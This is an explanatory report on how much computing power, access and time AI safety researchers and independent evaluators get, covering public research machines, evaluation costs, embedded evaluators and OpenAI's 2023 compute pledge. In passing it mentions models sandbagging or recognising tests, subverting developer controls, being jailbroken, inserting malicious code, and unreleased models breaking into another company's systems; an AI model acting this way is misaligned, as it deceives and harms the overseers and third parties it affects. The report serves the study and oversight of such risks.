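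Unlike NAIRR, Britain's AI Research Resource has a designated AI safety user. When the government announced the resource's expansion in 2023, it promised its Frontier AI Taskforce priority access. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The resource's largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, about 20 times as many as Utah's new machine has.

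Giving a government institute priority access lets it avoid the delays of peer review. It doesn't help evaluators outside government, who have to apply like other researchers. If the priority doesn't come with a fixed number of chips, it is also hard for outsiders to check, because it could mean a large permanent share or only an earlier place in the queue.

The European Union's AI Factories favour small companies. Each one combines a supercomputer with technical support, and the EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. Industrial users can apply through three routes, for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, up to 50,000, or larger amounts, which need a fuller review. Scientists apply separately. At the March 2026 rental rate, 5,000 hours on an H100 would cost about $11,750, and 50,000 hours about $117,500.

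The AI Factories aim to decide on these small awards within days, much closer to what an evaluator needs than NAIRR's three months. But they offer this speed because they want European companies to build AI products. A safety evaluator has to either use a route designed for businesses or compete with scientists from every other field.

### How far academics have fallen behind

The computing power of American universities is growing by about 18% a year, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). (HPC is high-performance computing.) If these rates held for five years, universities' computing power would multiply by 2.3 and industry's by almost 18, so the ratio of industry's to universities' would grow nearly eightfold.

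Shu and colleagues counted machines at more than 50 leading research institutions rather than surveying people. They included only installations with at least 100 GPUs or a speed of at least 100 teraflops (100 trillion calculations a second), and they left out temporary cloud allocations. Their count therefore misses much of what academics use, such as a laboratory's own eight-chip server or commercial cloud time obtained through NAIRR.

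The boundaries between the sectors are also unclear. Shu and colleagues group NSF-funded national centres with the national laboratories, but discuss Frontera, an NSF-funded machine at the University of Texas, with the university computers. Its successor, Horizon, should be about ten times as fast. Reclassifying one such machine could considerably change the universities' growth rate.

Comparisons of size are even less reliable. The survey reports speed on traditional scientific calculations for most university machines, but speed on AI calculations for a Meta cluster. AI calculations use less precise arithmetic, which the same chip can do many times faster, so Meta's lead looks larger than it would on a common measure.

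However, the growth figures may understate the gap in AI research, because the survey's industrial category includes computers at aerospace, energy and drug companies as well as AI data centres. Epoch AI expects the world's AI computing power to roughly triple in 2026, which is growth of 200%, compared with the survey's 78%. Universities would need an extraordinary building programme to keep up.

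### Why many academics said they were not short of chips

In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) asked researchers directly and found much less cause for alarm. Academics reported using about as many GPU-hours as industry researchers on their most compute-intensive projects. They were slightly more likely than industry researchers to worry that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

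Talent seemed to matter more than compute. About 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also gave up projects more often because they lacked data or staff than because they lacked compute.

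Gelles and colleagues collected almost all of these answers in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. They drew their sample from 27,172 people with American affiliations who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and 3,894 people in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial answers, from under 2% of the people in that pool. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia and 120 in industry. Most of the industry respondents worked for companies with over 500 employees, but few can have been training the largest models, because very few people did that work at the time.

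The similar GPU-hours don't show how much calculation each group could do, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using slower chips. Dollar spending doesn't show this either, and they had good reason to prefer hours, since many academics use machines that their university has already paid for and would report a cost of zero.

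People also adapt to the computing power they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Such a researcher rarely has to abandon a project for lack of chips, because they never start the ones that need many. The survey would record little constraint even if a shortage had shaped their whole career. But the same respondent saw several lifetimes' worth of good projects in areas that need less computing power, so the loss to science may be smaller than the gap in hardware implies.

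Even in 2022, academics were significantly more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. About 76% of all survey respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute. Academics who already used a lot of compute were the most worried group.

These results are compatible with those of Shu and colleagues. The gap is widest in research that needs the most computing power, and the few academics who do such research feel constrained by it. The low access that academics reported in *$100K or 100 Days* suggests that this group has since grown, but that survey reached only 50 researchers. It was also partly about training models, so it probably attracted people who wanted more chips. Neither survey covers the shortage of 2026, and a new one on the scale of Gelles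 and colleagues' would be more useful than further argument over the old results.

The shortage also affects whether grants or compute help researchers more. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute. Grants are more flexible, and the researcher usually knows best what a project needs. But $100,000 bought about 59,000 hours on an H100 at the October 2025 contract rate and only 43,000 five months later, while an award of hours on a public machine would have kept its value. A provider might also have refused a customer with so small a budget.

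### Which safety research fits on these machines

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, which requires the model's weights and enough memory to hold them. Each server in Utah's new machine has eight H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. A model with a trillion parameters, one of the largest with open weights, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it barely fits on one server. Recording the model's internal calculations or changing its weights takes more memory and therefore more servers.

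The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University is building a shared service that lets researchers examine the internal workings of large models without their universities having to set up the models themselves. It uses NAIRR resources and a cluster in Illinois. Sharing a model makes efficient use of scarce chips because one copy can serve many small experiments, whereas separate copies would sit idle for most of the day.

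NAIRR has supported other safety work on a modest scale. A Utah team has an award for detecting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while their output looked normal, and found a real risk.

Work that breaks into many independent pieces can run on spare GPU time. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a team in Wisconsin trained models in short stretches of spare time at 13 sites, with no loss of quality. A safety researcher who wants to train hundreds of small models under slightly different conditions could do the same. The method is much less suitable for one very large model, which needs tightly connected chips.

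Public machines fall furthest short in training. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. The table shows how long this and two smaller jobs would take if each had the whole machine to itself, ran at the same speed per chip and lost no time to faults.

| Job | GPU-hours | Utah, 264 chips | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
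| Eight chips for 30 days | 5,760 | 22 hours | 1 hour |
| 64 chips for 90 days | 138,240 | 22 days | 1 day |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 | 30.84 million | 13 years | 8 months |

An academic alignment project might well resemble one of the first two jobs. Researchers could retrain an existing open model to hide a harmful goal, then test whether a proposed method detects the goal. Neither machine is likely to run a single project for months, so academics can't realistically test how a safety method works when applied throughout a frontier model's training.

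No public machine holds the weights of the leading closed models, and more computing hours would not change that. Researchers can study open models instead, and for basic questions about how neural networks represent information, the results may often carry over. They are less likely to carry over for behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, such as recognising when they are being tested. They are least likely to support a claim about a specific product, because studying another company's model can't show whether that product is safe.

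The developer of a closed frontier model could in principle put the model's weights on a public machine, but it would worry about theft. Utah's computing centre, for example, has more than 2,000 users and collaborators, and openness is a large part of its purpose. A sealed section of a public machine might address that worry, but it would lose the sharing that makes public machines efficient. Until someone builds one, academics who want to study the inside of a closed frontier model depend on its developer for access.

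## What independent evaluators can afford and are allowed to run

Independent evaluators also depend on developers for access to closed models. They need money for computing power, permission to use a model before its release, and time to test it. They can raise money elsewhere, but only the developer can grant permission or delay a release to give them more time.

The best-known evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government.

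### What a test costs

Evaluators mostly use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. In older benchmarks, a model typically answers thousands of short questions. In newer ones, an agent works through a long task with tools such as a web browser, and a single attempt can use millions of tokens.

The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of test results, surveys the cost of these tests in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One of the survey's main examples is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks cost HAL about $40,000, for 21,730 runs averaging $1.84 each. A run is an agent's attempt at one task.

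Costs vary widely around the average. Running one agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost from $7.80 to $2,829. Part of the difference comes from the model's price per token, and part from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and decides what it sees at each step. In one study, the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. Spending more doesn't reliably produce better results. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. But an evaluator usually has to pay to try several set-ups to find out which works best.

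PaperBench is among the most expensive benchmarks. The agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, writing the code and running the experiments. Using OpenAI's o1 model cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 in total, and grading the work with another model added $1,320. OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also made a version for groups that could not afford this, in which the agent writes the code but doesn't run it. This version costs less than half as much but doesn't test whether the code works.

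These prices cover testing each agent once, and one run can be very misleading. On a customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If the agent had a 60% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight runs less than 2% of the time. It could evidently do some tasks reliably and was lucky on others, and a single run can't distinguish the two.

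| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Highest cost, one run | Same, eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | One model answers questions in 42 scenarios | $10,926 | $87,408 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent fixes 50 software problems | $1,600 | $12,800 |
| GAIA | One agent does general assistant tasks | $2,829 | $22,632 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions | $5,500 | $44,000 |
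| PaperBench | One agent reproduces 20 papers | $9,500 | $76,000 |

Eight runs of everything in HAL would cost about $320,000. HAL has paused its testing of new models to work on reliability.

Safety evaluators also have reason to repeat tests because the behavior they are looking for is often rare. If an agent deceives its user once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At HAL's average price, that would cost about $5,500 per scenario.

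### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Question-and-answer tests now need much less computing power because researchers found that they could leave out most of the questions. Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. tinyBenchmarks reduced a test of 14,000 questions to 100 and estimated scores on the full test with an error of about 2%.

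This works because models differ mostly on a small share of the questions. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help to rank them. Each answer costs about the same, so leaving out 99% of the questions saves about 99% of the money.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to leave out. PaperBench has 20 papers, so cutting it 100-fold would leave less than one. The results are also noisier, since one broken tool early in a long task can ruin the rest of it. On two of HAL's benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs. Because of this noise, an evaluator needs many tasks to get a dependable average.

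The best method so far for reducing the cost of testing AI agents is to keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the agents' ranking, but each remaining task takes as long as before. No general method exists for shrinking tests in which the task is itself to train a model, as in some tests of whether AI can do AI research.

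A safety evaluator would probably save even less, because they need to know whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing, such as breaking into a well-defended network, rather than how models rank. A filter that drops tasks few earlier agents could solve would remove the ones that a new model might be the first to complete.

Sharing full records of test runs would also save money. A developer, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only the final score. If they published the full records, the next group could spend its budget on something new. Sharing is much harder before a model's release. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) class the outputs of its unreleased models as confidential, so evaluators cannot freely share them with one another.

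### What a small budget hides

An evaluator short of money could give each agent fewer tokens per task, but this changes the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured how frontier models' scores on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic and healthcare tasks changed as the token budget grew. Agents can use extra tokens for one longer attempt, with time to find and correct mistakes, or for several separate attempts.

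On AISI's own short hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on public software benchmarks by about 25%. Performance on a set of very hard academic questions rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million. AISI also has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

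Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. AISI measured this effect by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. On the hacking exercises, the leading models had a time horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

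An evaluator who could afford only the smaller budget would therefore report that the best models could handle two-hour hacking jobs. A criminal group with 20 times as much to spend could use the same models for jobs seven times as long. A test that runs out of tokens before it reaches the limit of a model's ability can be worse than no test, because the developer can cite the independent evaluator's reassuring result as a reason to release the model.

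Small token budgets also make models seem to improve more slowly than they do, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its hacking exercises doubled every 4.7 months, using 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released in the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. An evaluator who keeps the same budget will underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

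Extra computing power doesn't always help. On a benchmark of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. AISI tested the link between task length and tokens only for hacking and software, and individual tasks varied a lot around the trend.

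Large token budgets make evaluations expensive. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 78 hacking exercises, the number in AISI's analysis. It pays $15 per million tokens, the input price for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.1. If every attempt uses its full budget, one round costs about $2,900 at 2.5 million tokens per task and $58,500 at 50 million. Eight rounds at the larger budget would cost $468,000. Discounts for text the model has already read would lower these figures, and the higher price of output would raise them.

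An evaluator who can't pay this much can still avoid misleading people by publishing the whole curve of scores against tokens, as AISI recommends. If the curve is still rising when the money runs out, readers know the score is only a lower limit. AISI is also trying to predict large-budget results from cheaper runs, which would help small evaluators most.

### Days instead of weeks

Even an evaluator with enough money may be unable to spend it before a model comes out. In July 2026, some testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they quickly reached its rate limit.

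If the connection allows 1 million tokens a minute, one round of the 78 exercises at 50 million tokens each would take 65 hours for an evaluator with the connection to itself. If five evaluators shared it equally, each would need almost two weeks. If one of them had only three days, it would have to limit each exercise to about 11 million tokens, however much money it had.

Axios does not name the testers or the companies involved, so it is hard to tell how common these conditions were. METR's (2026) account of a security breach provides some support. In March, attackers stole a METR access key and used it for three weeks to run publicly available models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice partly because its staff were used to rate-limit errors when testing unreleased models. But METR adds that many of these errors were spurious, so they are weak evidence that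 the limits were too low.

The theft also shows that token prices did little to constrain METR. The developer had given it the credits for free, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. The stolen credits alone were worth 15 times what HAL spent on its whole comparison.

METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, free use of its models, or both, and promises that payment never depends on the results. These arrangements let evaluators run tests they could not otherwise afford, but the company being tested decides how much testing to support. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. This pressure exists even if no developer threatens to withdraw access.

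Permission to test a model also comes with conditions on what evaluators may publish. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). An evaluator can use this text to see whether a model was unable to do a task or failed it on purpose. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account of the evaluation (METR, 2026).

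Outside evaluators cannot run some tests even when they have permission. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. It asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major labs had the infrastructure to do so. OpenAI changed the tests in response to their recommendations. Such a review needs very little computing power, but the reviewers depend on the developer to run any experiment they suggest.

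Governments face some of the same limits. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work, meaning a way round its safeguards that worked across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said the serious attacks no longer worked in its own tests. But AISI was unable to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix was good enough.

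### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers can give evaluators more time by letting them test a model before it is finished. Outside testers have often received only the final version, shortly before release, a practice that Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticizes. By then, some of the danger may have passed or already caused harm. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

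METR had already tried a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models during a one-month period. In September, leading companies went further and promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic began giving METR such access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the information privately and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

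The first results came out in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, so readers know they are taking much of the argument on trust.

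It is less clear whether METR has its own compute budget at Anthropic. Employee-like access might mean that its staff request chips from the company's shared pool, as Anthropic's researchers do. If so, METR would have to compete with Anthropic's teams for the computing power it needs to assess their work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. The programme that followed in November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, appears much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. It covers four organisations:

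- **Apollo Research** is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are.
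- **Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will examine the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing power, but Transluce takes no other payment. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI promises Apollo Research the "tools and compute needed" for independent testing, and METR will work within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements".

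None of these promises includes a number, so an outsider can't tell whether "the compute needed" means 2.5 million tokens per task or 50 million. On AISI's hacking exercises, that was the difference between two hours and 14 hours. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might not achieve much if evaluators got too few resources.

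The publication terms also limit what Transluce can achieve with the computing power. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only for released models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so tests of the internal model could influence OpenAI's decisions, but Transluce could not use them to warn anyone else.

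### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) addresses money, permission and time together. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers should give evaluation teams adequate access, time and computing power, including enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The evaluations should also show the full extent of what a model can do, for instance by adjusting its computing power per task and the rate limits. These provisions are close to what one would recommend based on AISI's results.

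Under the code, developers should also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, developers should give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code sets no minimum in tokens or GPU-hours, so its effect depends largely on how regulators interpret "adequate". A fixed number would soon be out of date because useful test budgets have grown quickly. Regulators could instead treat a budget as inadequate if the model's scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. Developers would then have to pay for larger tests or acknowledge that the result was a lower limit on the model's ability.

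### Are paying customers crowding evaluators out?

METR's finances give good reason to doubt that the chip shortage has priced evaluators out. In late 2025, METR (2025) said that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That would pay for more than 220 comparisons on the scale of HAL, each with eight repeats. The money also has to cover salaries and may be spread over several years, but METR can clearly afford a lot of testing.

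Few other evaluators have that much money. A university group would need about $171,000 to compare six models on PaperBench with three runs each. Higher chip rents explain only a small part of such costs. One pass through RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research ability, takes up to 336 hours of H100 time, which would have cost $571 at the October 2025 contract rate and $790 in March 2026. That increase is trivial compared with the added cost of testing agents instead of using question-and-answer tests. A more serious obstacle than the higher rents was being unable to rent a few chips for a few days, which in the spring of 2026 was partly due to large customers.

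Falling prices may ease the problem for poorer evaluators. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $320,000 test would cost about $25,000 after one year and less than $2,000 after two.

But this is the price of a fixed level of ability, and it falls partly because smaller, newer models can match older, larger ones. An evaluator who has to test the newest model can't switch to a cheaper one as a business can, although they can save money on grading and on repeating old tests.

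The newest models also need longer tests. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost six-fold in a year. Judging by AISI's figures for how tokens rise with task length, testing a model at the limit of its ability would then take roughly 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year as the year before. The newest models' price per token would have to fall equally fast to keep the cost level. Anthropic's prices fell faster than that in the autumn of 2026, but during a price war, which may not last.

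Cheaper computing power also helps attackers. A dangerous ability that costs $130,000 to get out of a model when an evaluator tests it may cost only $10,000 a year later. Evaluators therefore need to spend more than a typical attacker could afford at the time of the test, or their conclusions will soon be out of date.

Crowding out is most plausible for unreleased models, because they run on the developer's own chips, and any chips that evaluators use cannot serve customers or train the next model. But a developer may also restrict access because it fears leaks, or because it has set up only a few servers for a model it has yet to launch. At least one developer was generous with its public models. It gave METR the credits that thieves stole and spent in the spring of 2026, when chips were very scarce.

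Transluce may soon provide better evidence. It can ask OpenAI for more access during its pilot, and it has promised to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refused more computing power but granted access to equally sensitive models and records, scarcity would be a more likely reason than secrecy.

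## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to safety research

Managers at an AI company decide how many chips its safety researchers get. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which in July 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems. People familiar with the work later said that the team leading this research never got close to that much.

### What OpenAI promised

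OpenAI made the pledge when it announced a new team, Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up that researcher's work.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) worded the pledge in two ways. OpenAI first promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", then later in the text added "over the next four years". It called the new Superalignment team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute was not all for that team. The effort was meant to add to OpenAI's existing work on making ChatGPT and its other current models safer.

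The words "to date" matter because OpenAI's compute was growing fast. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but a fifth of the 2023 total would soon be much less than a fifth of the whole. Even the team didn't know how to calculate the 20%. One person familiar with its work told Fortune that the pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

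Suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and its total tripled every year. The table shows how many chips safety research would get under four readings of the pledge, with its share of that year's total in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 (100 chips) | Year 2 (300) | Year 3 (900) | Year 4 (2,700) | Share over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 20% |
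| 20% of the 2023 chips every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 chips every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 chips for three years, then 17% | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 0.5% |

The first reading gives safety research 40 times as much compute as the last two. The second, which is probably closest to OpenAI's words, amounts to 2% of the company's compute over the period. That reading would still have given safety research a generous amount at the start. Leike wrote in 2023 that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported.

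Leaving most of the compute until last made some sense, since the team had to build its automated researcher before it could run thousands of copies. But the team also needed chips for the experiments required to build it.

### Refused requests

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work then told Fortune how OpenAI had allocated its chips.

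OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects. Superalignment's regular budget was far below 20% of the July 2023 compute, and managers routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. In December 2023, the team published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one of the sources, the team didn't have enough compute for its more ambitious ideas.

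Leike gave a similar account in public, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute".

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win disputes over compute. A sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The first account would mean that the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company, while the second would mean that even he, a co-founder and board member, couldn't get OpenAI to keep its promise.

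These sources were anonymous and sympathetic to the team, and nearly every research team wants more chips. But Leike made the complaint under his own name, and departing staff had reason to fear losing valuable shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions. The main gap in the evidence is what happened to the chips that Superalignment was refused, which may have gone to products or to other research.

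### The pledge since 2024

Later in 2024, Altman reaffirmed that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Unlike the original pledge, this one did not refer to OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, so it was potentially much larger. But "safety measures" is a far broader category than research on superintelligence, and OpenAI might already have been using a good deal of compute for it.

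According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Old chips do less work per hour, so if the team had 2% of the GPU-hours on chips a third as fast as OpenAI's average, it would have had only about 0.7% of the computing power.

If the pledge meant that most of the compute would come in the fourth year, a share of 1% to 2% would be consistent with it, but OpenAI closed the team before the first year ended. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has used towards the pledge. Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

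### Why safety work loses in an internal queue

Suppose a safety team asks for 1,000 chips for three months. If each chip could instead earn $5 an hour from customers, granting the request would cost the company about $10.9 million in sales. Managers can easily calculate that figure, but they can't say how much harm the research would prevent. Most of the benefit would also go to people outside the company.

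Safety research may compete for compute more with capability research, which makes models more powerful, than with customers. In the accounts Gan examined, one frontier lab spent most of its compute budget on work other than serving customers, and much of that work was probably capability research. Like safety research, capability research earns nothing at first, but managers can expect it to pay for itself later, and they fear falling behind. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its stock-market prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless AI can take over the work of improving AI.

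Whether chips for safety research should come from customer service or capability research depends on the effects of each choice. Taking them from customer service means customers get less service now, but new models still arrive on schedule. If the chips come from capability research, safety researchers have more time before each new level of ability, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer exposed to the risks of each level.

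In Gan's model, a lab loses less by taking compute for safety research from customers than from capability research, provided customers can use the chips freed when capability research finishes. If capability research takes more than about 64% of all compute, the lab loses less by taking from capability research, because trimming such a large share causes little delay. Gan puts the lab in the accounts above that threshold, based on a 73% share that also includes safety research.

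In the model, moderate sacrifices could also be worthwhile. If customers gave up the equivalent of about two months' service, mostly early on, the chance of a catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk were lower. Gan assumed these starting risks rather than estimating them, so the size of the reduction is only as reliable as the model.

Restricting capability research doesn't automatically give safety teams more chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026, early tests suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI limited it to its more secure systems. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the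 total fell by about 2%. OpenAI does not report how much of the reallocated compute, if any, went to safety work.

### Safety work inside ordinary development

OpenAI's leaders had a different view of how to do safety work. When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They put much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. A company that works this way can spend a lot on safety without giving a separate safety team many chips.

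Some of this spending is hard to separate from product development. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI classed it as an alignment technique in 2023, but it also makes chatbots more useful. Most of the computing power that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August 2026 was for testing safety and security improvements. Someone who knew only the model and the type of training would probably have counted these runs as capability research.

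The compute used for monitoring is easier to count. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new system for watching its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the pledge, but it shows how much a company's reported safety compute depends on what it counts as safety. If the system covered half of a company's work, monitoring would use about 9% of the company's compute. The company could report that 9% as safety compute even if it did no research on how to control future models.

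Altman and Brockman's argument is a good reason not to judge a company only by its safety team's budget. It is a weaker defence of how OpenAI handled its 2023 pledge, because the pledge was for work on a problem that OpenAI itself said existing techniques would not solve. Companies also have a commercial reason to make current models safe, since customers may leave if a model misbehaves. Safety research on future models is much easier to postpone, so a single total for all safety work could hide cuts to the research that most needs protection.

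### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development compute does not include the chips that serve customers. If it made up 70% of Anthropic's compute, safety work would have taken about 4% of the total.

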